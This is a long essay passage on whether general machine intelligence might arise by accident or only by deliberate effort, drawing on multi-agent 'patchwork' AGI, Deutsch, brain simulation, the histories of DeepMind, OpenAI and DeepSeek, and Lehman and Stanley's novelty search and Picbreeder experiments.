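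Errors can also accumulate as agents pass work along. Suppose each agent does its part correctly 95% of the time, its mistakes are independent of the others' and nobody checks the work. A job that passes through four agents will come out right about 81% of the time, but one that passes through twenty only about 36%. Agents could check one another, though this would help less if they were copies of the same model and tended to miss the same mistakes.

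Another difficulty is that the agents may be copies. If agents A, B, C and D all use the same language model with different tools, most of the network's general ability may come from that model. Its makers may have been trying to build AGI, even if the accountants who connected the agents only wanted a report.

Single agents may also improve so quickly that nobody needs the patchwork. Tomašev and colleagues wrote that most models could not reliably handle software tasks that take people more than three hours. By May 2026 METR, which runs such tests, had measured one model at 16 hours or more. An agent that can search, read filings and run code for that long could probably write the financial report by itself.

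Unlike Vinge, Tomašev and colleagues say how people might recognise when a network has become generally intelligent. It would routinely solve problems that no member could solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects. If the best single agent completed 60 of 100 varied tasks and the network completed 90, collaboration would account for the other 30. If the best agent could soon complete 90 as well, the network's lead would have been brief.

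They would also count a network that includes people as a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the goals and hired people only for narrow jobs, such as inspecting a building. If people set the goals and coordinated the work, the network's success would be little evidence of the machines' abilities.

The hypothesis can cover networks that people design to be generally intelligent, but Tomašev and colleagues are more concerned about networks that become so spontaneously, because people might not notice in time to make them safe. Such networks would be by-products in the sense that nobody aimed to make them generally intelligent. Genewein and colleagues, also mostly at Google DeepMind, describe groups of agents as one of four possible routes from AGI to superintelligence, in which machines that are already general become more powerful as a group.

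### A missing idea from philosophy

The physicist David Deutsch thinks that general intelligence depends on an idea nobody has had yet. In an essay extract published by the Oxford Martin School (2012), he claimed that nobody was then any better at programming an AGI than Alan Turing would have been. He was still sure that it was possible, because a brain is a physical object and he had argued in the 1980s that a universal computer could in principle simulate any physical object.

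Deutsch thinks researchers misunderstand how people create knowledge. The introduction to *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (Deutsch, 2019) explains that he follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientific theories are "bold conjectures" that people test against evidence but do not derive from it. On this view, a program that only looks for patterns in data would miss the most important step, which is making the conjecture.

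In *One of many roads to AGI (article on Medium)*, an online discussion, one contributor supports this view with the example of Einstein. He arrived at relativity by trying to reconcile existing explanations of motion and electricity, rather than in response to a pressing observation. Astronomers observed some of the theory's strangest consequences only later. A program trained on every measurement available in 1905 might have predicted the next measurement very well without ever proposing that time passes at different rates for different observers.

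Programmers can usually say in advance what a program should achieve. Hillis, for example, could count how many words his evolved programs had put in the right order. But nobody can write such a test for an explanation that no one has thought of. In *Creative blocks*, Deutsch says the distinctive ability of human brains "cannot be specified" the way other features of programs can. He looks to philosophy because philosophers study how knowledge grows. He thinks only one idea may be missing, although it would have to be "one of the best ideas ever".

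Goertzel replied in the essay "The Real Reasons We Don't Have AGI Yet". He blamed more ordinary obstacles, including weak computers, a lack of money and the difficulty of making many complicated parts work together. Emerj's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence According to Ben Goertzel* reports that he considers the missing element to be "cognitive synergy", the idea that the parts of a mind should help one another when they get stuck. A robot that cannot see its owner's keys, for example, might remember where she usually leaves them, then work out that she must have dropped them on the way in.

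If Goertzel is right, engineers can make progress by building and combining parts without a new theory of knowledge, whereas if Deutsch is right, more money and faster computers should achieve very little until someone has the crucial idea. Language models are a problem for Deutsch's view because they have become much more capable as companies have used more data and computing power, without any such breakthrough in philosophy. Genewein and colleagues mention a single batch of hundreds of AI-produced mathematical manuscripts, many with proofs that a computer can check.

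Deutsch could answer that a proof is something people can specify a test for. He told The Spectator that large language models "are not the way" to achieve AGI. *Knowledge creation and its risks*, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's summary of his Cambridge talk, includes the claims that progress in AI is not progress in AGI and that AGIs would be people. By this standard, a machine could do most of the work of accountants, lawyers and mathematicians and still not be an AGI. That makes his theory harder to refute but less useful for predicting when machines will be able to do such work.

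On Deutsch's view, other fields could at most supply ingredients for general intelligence. A philosopher trying to understand science might discover how people create explanations, and a programmer could then use that discovery to build an AGI. But his view leaves almost no room for someone to build an AGI while pursuing another goal. If nobody can program creativity without first understanding it, an advertising company is very unlikely to do so by accident.

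### Copying the brain

Brain simulation might avoid Deutsch's problem. The brain already creates explanations, so a sufficiently accurate copy should be able to as well, even if its makers do not know how it does so.

The neuroscientist Henry Markram said in 2009 that scientists could build a human brain within ten years. In 2013 the European Union began funding his Human Brain Project, which had a planned budget of more than €1 billion over a decade. Its researchers wanted to combine the scattered results of neuroscience in a simulation of the human brain, and to use what they learned to treat disease and design new kinds of computer.

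Many neuroscientists thought the plan was premature. In 2014 hundreds of them signed an open letter that criticised the project's aims and management and threatened a boycott. The project then changed its leadership and focused more on tools that other researchers could use. It ended in 2023 after spending about €600 million. It had produced detailed maps of the brain, computers with circuits modelled on neurons, and EBRAINS, an online collection of data and software for brain research, but no working simulation of a whole human brain.

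In 2015 Markram's related Blue Brain Project published a simulation of about 31,000 neurons from a rat's brain. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, nearly three million times as many.

The Human Brain Project's failure to reach its original goal suggests that copying a brain requires understanding a lot about it. Researchers have to decide which details of a neuron matter, just as the physicists had to know what their colliding particles must conserve. If a simulated brain did nothing intelligent, they would not know whether they had left out an important chemical, connected the neurons wrongly or failed to give it enough to learn from. The project's failure does not prove that the goal is impossible, however, especially since its researchers spent much of the money on other things.

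If simulating a brain works, general intelligence might appear quite suddenly, because a copy missing one essential detail might do nothing useful. The intelligence would be a by-product in aim if the researchers had built their simulation only to study epilepsy. If engineers then used the finished simulation to build a thinking machine, that machine would be a by-product in ingredients.

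## The case that general intelligence has to be built on purpose

Every accidental route to general machine intelligence needs someone who has very powerful methods and little curiosity about what else they could do. The LessWrong commenter who expected AGI to come from someone trying to create it thought this combination unlikely. Spelled out, the commenter's argument has three premises:

1. If a method is strong enough to produce general intelligence by mistake, someone could use it to produce general intelligence on purpose.
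2. People will recognise how strong the method is before anyone stumbles into general intelligence with it.
3. Some of those people will want general intelligence and have the means to build it.

If all three premises are true, a deliberate attempt will probably succeed first. The commenter stated only the first premise and more or less assumed the other two, which are much easier to doubt. Even if the argument works, it does not show that general intelligence could not emerge by accident.

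### A mistake that someone could repeat

People could almost certainly do on purpose what they could do by mistake. If an advertising firm's copywriting program unexpectedly learns law and accounting, anyone with the same data and computers could train the same program in the hope of that result. But before the accident they would have had no particular reason to try it, since they might have had twenty other methods that looked just as promising.

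Suppose a method produces general intelligence once someone spends $100 million on computing. The advertising firm could reach that sum in stages, because each improvement brings in more advertising revenue, which pays for the next. A laboratory that wants general intelligence but has only $10 million would have to persuade investors that another $90 million will be enough. If nobody can tell how strong a method is before scaling it up, investors have little reason to agree, and the advertising firm may build general intelligence first without having foreseen it.

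Researchers have often misjudged what their methods could do. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) recalled that people once expected solving chess to reveal how to build human-level intelligence, but the solution turned out to be a search through a huge number of moves. Deep learning, by contrast, surprised people by succeeding at many different problems after decades of research. OpenAI concluded that it was hard to predict when human-level AI would come within reach.

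Even people who were looking for general intelligence have missed promising routes to it. A LessWrong *Book review* of Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, a 2026 history of DeepMind, says that around 2019 the company underestimated how reliably models would improve with size and computing power, and fell behind for a while as a result. Hassabis and his colleagues had dismissed OpenAI's work as brute force.

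However, another field could produce general intelligence first only if everyone trying to build it made the same mistake. DeepMind's error helped OpenAI, which had the same goal, rather than an advertising firm. When several laboratories try different methods, only one has to choose well. They are also more likely to notice success, because a researcher who wants general intelligence will test a copywriting program on law and accounting, while an advertising firm will probably measure how many clicks its advertisements get.

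The original poster on LessWrong objected that the people trying to build AGI had little support from respectable people. The poster also doubted that a government would fund AGI for its own sake, since even strange government projects usually have an official purpose, such as finding threats to national security. The commenter expected most of the work to come from academic research or perhaps a government arms race. Neither mentioned private laboratories with very rich backers.

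### Why single tasks may not add up

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, thought researchers could not reach general intelligence just by solving one problem after another. In *Artificial Intelligence: What It Is, and What It Should Be*, Wang (2006) argues that solutions to particular problems mix general principles with tricks that work in only one domain, and that separating them afterwards is very difficult. For example, a program that reads American ZIP codes may owe much of its accuracy to the assumption that every character is one of ten digits. That assumption doesn't help with reading text that contains letters, and the programmer cannot simply delete it if the rest of the program depends on it.

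Wang also doubted that people could join many such programs into a general one, because their makers would have relied on different assumptions. He compared the programs to tools. For almost any job, someone can design a tool that works better than bare hands, but a bundle of tools cannot replace the hands. He wanted researchers to build a general core that learned from experience, chose among specialised tools and did its best when no tool was available.

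The programming blog Pointers Gone Wild took the opposite view in 2015. Its author argued that a single algorithm for general intelligence would be surprising because the brain has many specialised parts. The author expected people to build something like AGI by combining image classifiers, planners, speech recognisers and other components. Someone would still have to combine them, which the author expected to be difficult. The two writers therefore disagree more about the design of a general machine than about whether anyone must intend to build it.

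Today's language models support Wang's view in one respect. A single learning method has covered many subjects, and the models can use calculators and search engines much as his core would use tools. But he wanted machines that could cope with too little knowledge and computing power, and these models needed enormous amounts of text and hardware. His own reasoning system covers a far narrower range of subjects than they do.

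Another of Wang's comparisons may help his opponents. He says we can grow a tree but cannot make a leaf by itself, so reproducing the whole of intelligence may be easier than reproducing one part. If so, a company that wants to reproduce only one part perfectly has to build the whole, which is how a driving problem is supposed to work. But most companies, like the users of spam filters, can manage with an imperfect substitute for the part they need.

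In the same year, the cognitive scientist Nicholas Cassimatis focused more on researchers' careers. His paper *Artificial Intelligence and Cognitive Science have the Same Problem* points out that a researcher can win a good reputation with a more accurate program for labelling nouns and verbs, without ever having to show that it brings human-level intelligence any closer. A researcher who also tries to explain intelligence has a harder job and will usually publish less.

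Cassimatis gives an example of an ability that a researcher writing something like the noun-and-verb program never has to explain. People know that a hill symbol on a map means there is a hill, unless the mapmaker was lying or a developer has since levelled the ground. Nobody could have taught them every exception in advance, but they recognise one almost immediately.

Cassimatis compared the situation to the study of birds. Scientists could predict how birds mate and how fast they flap their wings without finding out what keeps them in the air. If they had judged the Wright brothers' aeroplane by how well it matched the data on birds, they would have thought it a failure because its wings did not flap. Cassimatis wanted a separate field, with its own funding and standards, in which researchers would have to make progress on intelligence itself.

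Cassimatis also thought that if computer chess researchers had aimed not for grandmaster strength but for programs that could learn new games and carry skills between them, searching through more moves would not have been enough. DeepMind later chose a similar goal, and in 2015 it published a method that let a program learn 49 Atari games from the screen image and the score. The more general goal led to a more general method, but DeepMind had to train the program afresh for each game, so it still could not carry skills between games as Cassimatis had wanted.

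His argument is mainly about speed. He accepts that in half a century people made great progress in understanding intelligence while working in fields that mostly had other aims, but he thinks they would make more if large numbers of them tried to understand it.

Mitchell lists four common fallacies about AI. The first is the belief that narrow and general intelligence lie on a single continuum, so that any improvement on one task is a step towards a general machine. People described Deep Blue and Watson as such steps. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had criticised the same reasoning decades earlier, quoting his brother Stuart, who said it was like claiming that a monkey climbing a tree was making progress towards the moon.

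Mitchell's third example was GPT-3, an early language model, which someone had called a step towards general intelligence. This example is weaker now, because developers have since built much more general models by similar methods. She was right that success at one task does not prove that a method will generalise, but it may generalise anyway, and observers can't always tell early on whether it will.

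Researchers who set out to build general intelligence may also choose methods that can't produce it. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) reports that some scholars suspect benchmarks have narrowed AI research, as developers learn to do well on particular tests rather than to build more general abilities. Wang gave a similar warning twenty years earlier, that for any fixed set of test problems, someone could design a system that solved them and could do nothing else.

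### What customers will pay for

Companies may also have no reason to make their products generally intelligent. A parcel company needs a program that reads addresses, and it gains nothing if the program can also discuss poetry. Goertzel, in *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), says that until very recently every AI system in practical use was clearly narrow, and that no serious researcher claimed otherwise. We would expect this if companies stop improving a product once it is good enough. But nobody knew how to build a general system then, so companies might have built narrow ones for that reason instead.

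Generality also has a technical drawback. Goertzel argues that no machine with limited resources can be equally good at learning everything, and Wang accepts that the most efficient solution to a problem is almost always specific to it. A company that pays for breadth it doesn't use will therefore tend to lose to a competitor that buys something simpler.

The usual reply is that one general system may be cheaper than many special ones. Suppose a narrow program costs $1 million and a general system costs $40 million. A company with one task will buy the narrow program, but a company with 60 tasks would save $20 million by buying the general system. It may save more later, because narrow systems usually need people to reprogram them when the job changes even slightly. Few parcel companies have 60 such tasks, but a software supplier with 60 customers might have that many.

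A supplier that spends $40 million on a general system is producing generality on purpose, but it may not want general machine intelligence. It might start with 60 tasks, add another 100 because customers ask for them, and keep deliberately extending the system until it can do most kinds of intellectual work, without anyone ever having chosen that result.

This is a more plausible accident than a spam filter suddenly learning law. The commenter divides people into those who want general intelligence and those who do not, and this supplier falls in between. It could still lose to a laboratory that wanted general intelligence from the start, because the laboratory can work on abilities that no customer has asked for yet, but the supplier has the advantage that its customers pay for the research as it goes along.

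### DeepMind and its backers

Hassabis, Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. According to TIME, their mission was to solve intelligence by developing AGI and then use it to solve humanity's problems. Legg told the magazine that Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, had thought his forecast for general machine intelligence "pretty crazy". If even two believers in neural networks thought so, most of the field probably did too.

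Digitopoly's *Book Review* (2026) of Mallaby's history says that London had good engineers but little venture capital, and that Hassabis had almost nobody to ask for money except a few wealthy individuals. He and Legg looked for funding in America instead. The newsletter Millicosm's *Book Review* says that Legg took him to the Singularity Summit, a convention for people who expected superhuman machines. There they met Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about the dangers of such machines and introduced them to the investor Peter Thiel.

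Thiel's fund invested, partly because the idea was unfashionable. Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, joined in later rounds. In a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he put his fund's eventual stake at about 1%. The LessWrong poster was right that AGI had few respectable supporters, but wrong to assume that its supporters could not pay for a laboratory, since some of them were very rich and went to the same meetings as the people who wanted to build it.

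Thiel had stopped investing by late 2012 because, according to the LessWrong *Book review*, he thought the work had become too expensive and too mainstream. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Facebook had offered more, but Hassabis turned it down after deciding that Mark Zuckerberg did not see why AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Hassabis mainly wanted computing power, and Google could credibly promise it.

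DeepMind's sale to Google weakens the premise that people who want general intelligence will have the means to build it. DeepMind had that goal and a great deal of talent, but it came to depend on Google, which made most of its money from search advertising. Google's business supplied resources for AGI research, but DeepMind had chosen the goal four years before the sale.

### OpenAI's aim, then and now

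When OpenAI announced its founding in December 2015, it said its goal was "to advance digital intelligence" in the way most likely to benefit humanity, without any need to make a profit. It did not use the term AGI, but it thought AI might eventually match people at virtually every intellectual task, and it wanted to be a leading research institution when human-level AI came within reach.

Sam Altman, one of OpenAI's founders, was later more explicit. In *Reflections*, a January 2025 blog post, he wrote that they started OpenAI because they believed AGI was possible and wanted to work out how to build it. He gave much the same reason in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. By then he was running a company that had told investors and customers it would build AGI, so he may remember the original purpose as clearer than it was.

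Better evidence comes from the day of the announcement, when Popular Science's *New ‘OpenAI’ Artificial Intelligence Group Formed By Elon Musk* described the group's goal as making AI less narrow, with an algorithm "that can do it all" as the ultimate aim of the research. The announcement on OpenAI's website has changed slightly since 2015. The copy published the day it came out, in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), says that AI should be as widely distributed "as is possible safely", but the current version omits "safely". The sentence about advancing digital intelligence is the same in both.

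Altman recalls that very few people cared about the project and that most of those who did expected it to fail. In OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), he calls the plan "crazy, unlikely, and unprecedented". Its backers nevertheless committed $1 billion. They included Altman, Elon Musk, Thiel, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Amazon's cloud-computing business. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) also noted that prominent engineers had joined, including Ilya Sutskever from Google.

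By 2015 the ambition was spreading to established companies. Mitchell quotes Zuckerberg announcing that year that Facebook hoped to surpass human level in vision, hearing, language and "general cognition" within five to ten years. Zuckerberg had apparently changed his mind since Hassabis turned him down. This supports the idea that once methods begin to look strong enough, people with money will want general intelligence, even if their business is something else.

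OpenAI set out to build general intelligence, but Altman admits that in the early days it was difficult to know what to work on. The founders expected to do research and had no idea that they would have to build a product company or that they would need so much capital. They thought they would spend only a tiny fraction of the $1 billion in the first few years. OpenAI later sold products to pay for its original goal, whereas on the accidental route a company builds a product first and general intelligence follows from it.

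### The trading firm that chose AGI

The best test of the stock-market theory is probably DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory whose R1 model came close to the best American reasoning models when it appeared in January 2025. DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund in Hangzhou that uses computers to choose its trades. Liang Wenfeng, who co-founded the fund, set up DeepSeek as a separate company in 2023, and High-Flyer paid for it.

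The trading firm High-Flyer produced a leading AI laboratory, DeepSeek, after announcing that it would pursue AGI. The theory predicts that such a laboratory would grow out of ever more general trading programs, but DeepSeek instead trained language models on text and computer code. Liang told the Chinese business publication 36Kr in 2023 that this work had no direct connection with finance.

High-Flyer had by then bought about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips. Liang said that trading alone would have needed very few of them, and that he and his colleagues bought so many mainly because they were curious about what AI could do. This suggests that market competition was not what pushed the fund towards more powerful AI. He also said that many of the fund's core staff were AI specialists who had tried several other fields before settling on finance. On his account, an interest in AI led them to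 trading, and their trading profits later let them return to AI on a larger scale.

Liang was also trying to recruit researchers, who may find curiosity more attractive than profit, and outsiders cannot inspect High-Flyer's trading programs to see how general they have become. But his account fits what the company did. Trading supplied DeepSeek's chips, its money and some of its engineers, so its models are by-products of trading in that sense. Building them was still a deliberate choice, because Liang had decided to pursue AGI before DeepSeek existed. Simons likewise chose where his trading fortune went, and gave a great deal of it to mathematics and autism research.

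## Whether aiming at a distant goal helps or misleads

Liang chose AGI as his goal before he had a laboratory. The computer scientist Kenneth Stanley and his former student Joel Lehman think that aiming at such an ambitious goal can keep people from reaching it, because the work that leads there may look like a step in the wrong direction. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives the example of a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you try to pull your fingers out. You have to push them further in to get free, which looks like failure if you judge each move by how far your fingers have come out.

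Lehman and Stanley use the term "stepping stone" for an intermediate result that makes a later one possible. They call a problem deceptive if the moves that seem to bring you closer lead to a dead end. In one of Stanley's examples, reported in Quanta Magazine's *Computers Evolve a New Path Toward Human Intelligence*, if a time traveller had persuaded the developers of vacuum tubes to work on laptops instead, we would now have neither.

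People who expect general machine intelligence to come from other fields could argue that the stepping stones to it may look nothing like intelligence. Researchers who set out to build it may then pass them over, while people with other interests find them.

### How novelty search works

Lehman and Stanley tested the idea on simulated robots, each controlled by a small neural network. An ordinary evolutionary program, like the one Hillis used for sorting, scores each network in a batch by how close it comes to the goal and breeds from the best. Novelty search changes only the score:

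1. Run each robot and record what it did, such as where in a maze it stopped.
2. Compare this behaviour with that of the other robots in the batch, and with an archive of earlier behaviours that were unusual when they first appeared.
3. Give the robot a high score if even the most similar of these behaviours are very different from its own.
4. Add the behaviour to the archive if its score is above a set threshold.
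5. Breed from the highest scorers and start again.

The score is the sparseness of the area around the new behaviour:

ρ(x) = [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)] / k

Here x is the new behaviour, μ₁ to μₖ are the k known behaviours nearest to it, and dist measures how much two behaviours differ. The score is the average distance from x to these k behaviours.

Suppose k is 3 and the goal is just behind a wall. Robot A drives into a dead end and stops 2 metres from the goal. Dozens of earlier robots did the same, and the nearest three stopped 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 metres from A, so its novelty is 0.2. Robot B drives the other way and stops in an empty corridor 30 metres from the goal. The nearest three earlier robots stopped 6, 8 and 10 metres from B, so its novelty is 8.

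A program that rewards closeness to the goal will breed from robot A, whose offspring will probably keep hitting the wall. Novelty search will breed from robot B. After several of B's offspring have stopped in the corridor, stopping there is no longer new, so the program next gives high scores to robots that reach the end and turn the corner. If the corridor leads to the goal, one of them will eventually get there, although the program never rewarded robots for approaching it.

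### The mazes and the walking robot

Lehman and Stanley ran each method 40 times on two mazes. In the medium maze, both methods produced a successful robot in every run, but novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average and the goal-driven search about 56,000. In the hard maze, where a robot had to move well away from the goal before it could get there, the goal-driven search succeeded in 3 of its 40 runs and novelty search in 39. Choosing the parents at random succeeded in 4 runs, so rewarding closeness to the goal worked no better in this maze than random selection.

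They then simulated a two-legged robot that had 15 seconds to walk as far as it could. Over 50 runs, novelty search produced robots that walked 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for a search that rewarded distance. The best robot from novelty search walked 13.7 metres, about twice as far as the best from the other method. Early in the search, a robot that lunges forward and falls over can travel farther than one that has begun to swing its legs rhythmically, even though rhythmic swinging leads to walking. In more than 40% of the runs that rewarded distance, the search settled on a robot that took fewer than four steps.

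These results are better evidence against a particular measure of progress than against having a goal. In the mazes, the goal-driven search measured closeness in a straight line, ignoring the walls. If it had measured how far each robot still had to drive, moving along the right corridor would always have counted as progress, and the search would probably have done much better.

Lehman and Stanley could reply that you can't measure the remaining distance to a goal without knowing the route. They think that the more ambitious a goal is, the harder it is to know in advance which intermediate results to reward. This seems right about general intelligence, since researchers who disagree about what it is are unlikely to agree on how far away it is.

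### Where novelty search fails

Novelty search also benefited from choices made by the people who set it up. They judged a robot's behavior by where it stopped, and the task was to stop in a particular place. They also enclosed the maze. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the outer walls, a robot could earn a high score by wandering into a new part of the empty space outside, without learning anything about the maze. Novelty search then succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs. Goal-driven search also did poorly, succeeding in 2.

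In the enclosed maze, Lehman and Stanley also tried describing each robot by 200 points along its route instead of by its final position. This allowed vastly more behaviours, yet novelty search did about as well as before. The number of possible behaviours seems to matter less than whether the robot learns something useful from the easiest ways of being different, which it did not in the open maze.

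The success of novelty search also depends on what it compares. In another test, it treated two robots as similar if they finished equally far from the goal, even on opposite sides of it. It then solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs, because a robot that reached an unexplored corridor could be treated as similar to one in a familiar dead end.

Novelty search also does not reward improving a solution once it has found one, because a robot that reaches the goal clumsily is as novel as one that gets there smoothly. Lehman and Stanley suggest using novelty to find a rough solution and then a goal to refine it, and they warn readers not to conclude that novelty search is simply better. They cite a 2009 study by Jean-Baptiste Mouret, who repeated the maze experiment with a different evolutionary program. The program found solutions fastest when it rewarded novelty alone, but it found more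 exact ones when it rewarded both novelty and closeness to the goal.

Later researchers found that combining novelty with performance worked better on several other tasks. In 2011 Giuseppe Cuccu and Faustino Gomez tested this on a puzzle in which a simulated bulldozer pushes blocks to the edges of a grid, and got better results from a blend of the two than from either alone. In 2012 Mouret and Stéphane Doncieux compared many methods on three robot tasks. The most efficient methods optimised performance and variety of behaviour as two separate objectives.

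Stanley and Lehman also developed a system in which solutions compete only against similar ones, just as worms do not compete with whales, according to Quanta Magazine. Each group improves, but a good solution of one kind cannot eliminate a promising but less developed one of another kind. Related methods helped a six-legged robot walk again after it lost a leg.

### Pictures that nobody was looking for

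Much of Stanley's confidence comes from Picbreeder, a website that he and his students built. *Picbreeder*, by Secretan, Beato and colleagues, describes how people used the site to evolve pictures and to continue from those that others had evolved. A user saw 15 pictures, chose one or more, and got a new set of variations on them. Each picture came from a small neural network that calculated the colour of each point from its position, and random changes to the network produced the variations.

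Almost every picture that such networks can draw is a meaningless blob, yet users found butterflies, teapots and a skull. Stanley found a car after starting from another user's picture of an alien's face. He was hoping for more aliens, but the eyes moved down and began to look like wheels. He says in his slides, *The Picbreeder Experiment*, that he would never have chosen the alien if he had wanted a car. He traced the ancestry of other popular pictures and found that they too had usually come from something quite different. He concluded that "you can only find things by not looking for them".

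Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested this by trying to evolve six of the pictures again, this time on purpose. They used the same kind of network and the same evolutionary program, but replaced the human user with a formula that scored each picture by its resemblance to the target. They made 20 attempts at each picture, each lasting up to 30,000 generations of 150 pictures.

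| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful attempts out of 20 | Average generations when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 | 3,774 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | – |

Woolley and Stanley argue that a formula better at comparing pictures would have made matters worse. For about the first seven generations, the ancestors of the eye looked nothing like an eye, so an accurate formula would have given them very low scores. They had survived because someone found them attractive in themselves.

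A harder objection to answer is that Picbreeder's users could succeed by finding anything interesting, whereas the program had to find one particular skull. Similarly, dealing 13 cards from a shuffled pack always gives you some hand, but you could deal all day without getting the same hand again. Woolley and Stanley partly accept this objection when they suggest that Picbreeder's real achievement was to keep producing interesting pictures in general. But someone who wants general machine intelligence would not be satisfied with just any interesting machine. Many designs might count as generally intelligent, which makes the target larger than one skull, but nobody knows by how much.

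Unlike the formula, the users could also recognise a face or a wing, and they had some sense of which pictures were worth developing. Researchers have recently replaced them with AI models that can interpret images. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) set out to recreate the conditions that made Picbreeder work, rather than its particular pictures. Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* reports that such models tend to return to the same kinds of picture and to refine an idea when a person might have dropped it for something unexpected. Giving the models different personalities helped, and in some runs their pictures were about as varied in subject as the ones people had found. Having no goal is evidently not enough if whoever is choosing the pictures has narrow tastes.

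### The same skull, drawn in two ways

Stanley's claim that people can find such pictures only by not looking for them turned out to be too strong. He later helped to show that a program could reproduce the skull when given it as a target. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks. They rearranged the original skull's network into regular layers, replaced its settings with random ones and trained it to copy the picture. The copy looked identical. The rearrangement mattered, because gradient descent failed on the irregular wiring that Picbreeder had evolved. But the failures of 2011 evidently owed a good deal to the search method, and not only to having a target.

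The two networks were very different inside. Each part of such a network produces its own pattern across the whole picture, so Kumar and colleagues could look at every intermediate step. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appeared early and later parts built on it. In the trained network, it appeared only in the final picture, and the earlier steps were a disorderly patchwork.

They then changed one setting at a time. In the Picbreeder network, one setting opened and closed the skull's mouth and another made the skull wink. In the trained network, every change distorted the picture in a meaningless way. Kumar and colleagues call the orderly arrangement a "unified factored representation" because it stores each regularity once and keeps independent features separate. They call the disorderly one a "fractured entangled representation" and compare it to code copied and pasted until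 nobody can safely change it.

They think the order of discovery explains much of the difference. Picbreeder's users had found symmetry, and then something like a face, long before anyone saw a skull, so the skull inherited both. Gradient descent optimized directly for the skull, and nothing in that process rewarded finding symmetry first.

A more interesting version of the argument against goals is that even if you reach your goal by aiming at it, the result may be hard to build on. The second skull suggests how a company could end up with the kind of system Wang warned about, one that passes a fixed set of tests and can do nothing else.

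It is much less clear whether large models have this problem. Kumar and colleagues found that GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but gave the wrong total for chickens, ducks and geese, as if it had learned to add separately for each kind of object. GPT-4 got both right. They accept that GPT-4 may have learned a single method of adding, or may only have seen enough examples to hide the gaps. They describe their skull image as a toy case and do not claim that gradient descent must always produce disorder. Language models gained broad skills from one fixed training objective, which is a reason not to generalise too quickly from a single image.

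Others have since found that the disorder has causes besides the goal. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, kept the wiring pattern of a Picbreeder network but trained its other settings from scratch with gradient descent, and some of the symmetry returned. They also repeatedly removed duplicate parts from an ordinary trained network, which reduced it from 5,477 connections to 343 and made its internal patterns more orderly. The number of layers also had to be about right. The trained networks still fell short of the originals, but these results suggest that a program with a fixed target can recover some of the order if its designers choose a suitable structure.

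The order seems useful. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, repeatedly retrained networks on one part of a picture and then checked the rest. Neural networks often lose old knowledge when they learn something new, but the orderly networks lost substantially less than the disorderly ones. This held only when the change suited the network's existing structure and was not too large. For example, an orderly network that has learned that faces are symmetrical will not cope well with an asymmetrical face.

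### A search without a goal can serve someone who has one

Stanley's colleague Jeff Clune, who also worked on the 2025 paper, thinks open-ended discovery is probably the fastest route to AGI. Quanta Magazine describes POET, a program that he, Stanley and others built as a small step in that direction. It evolves both obstacle courses and the robots that cross them, and sometimes moves a robot from one course to another. One robot learned to cross flat ground while dragging a knee. It then had to learn to stand upright on a course with stumps, and when it returned to flat ground it was much faster.

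The people who built POET had a final goal, although the program itself did not. Clune wants AGI and proposes to get it from a program that doesn't aim at it. If he succeeds, general machine intelligence will not be an unintended by-product, because he was trying to produce it. Lehman and Stanley also had a goal in mind when they checked whether each robot had reached the end of the maze.

The argument against objectives therefore supports the accidental route less than it first appears to. It gives people who want general intelligence a reason to explore widely and to keep odd results that they can't yet use. It would favour other fields only if those people couldn't do this, perhaps because their funders insisted on visible progress. For example, the National Science Foundation, which pays for much of America's basic research, turned down Stanley's application for Picbreeder because its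 objective was not clear.

### Whether research is like a maze

Unlike a robot in the hard maze, researchers can read about others' failures, think about an approach before trying it, and change their measure of progress when it stops working. But the maze's outer walls limited where a robot could go, and research has no such limit. A scientist could count the grains in a different bucket of sand every day and always get a new result. Researchers therefore need some sense of what is worth knowing to limit their search.

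A more direct test is to start from useful results and find out what the people who produced them were trying to do. Two American studies tried this in the 1960s and reached opposite conclusions.

The Department of Defense set up Project Hindsight to find out whether its research had been worth the money. Teams of scientists and engineers examined 20 weapons systems, including the Minuteman missile and the C-141 transport aircraft, and identified 710 advances that had made them better than their predecessors. Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson reported in *Science* in 1967 that 91% of these advances were technology and 9% were science. Nearly all had a practical purpose, usually a military one, and only 0.3%, or about two, came from research without one.

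The National Science Foundation then paid for a study called TRACES, which the research institute of the Illinois Institute of Technology published in 1968. Its researchers traced the history of five innovations: the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, the video tape recorder, magnetic materials called ferrites, and a technique for trapping unstable molecules for study. They found about 340 important events. Roughly 70% were "non-mission" research, which scientists did for the sake of knowledge rather than for a particular use. Another 20% were research with a practical mission, and 10% were development.

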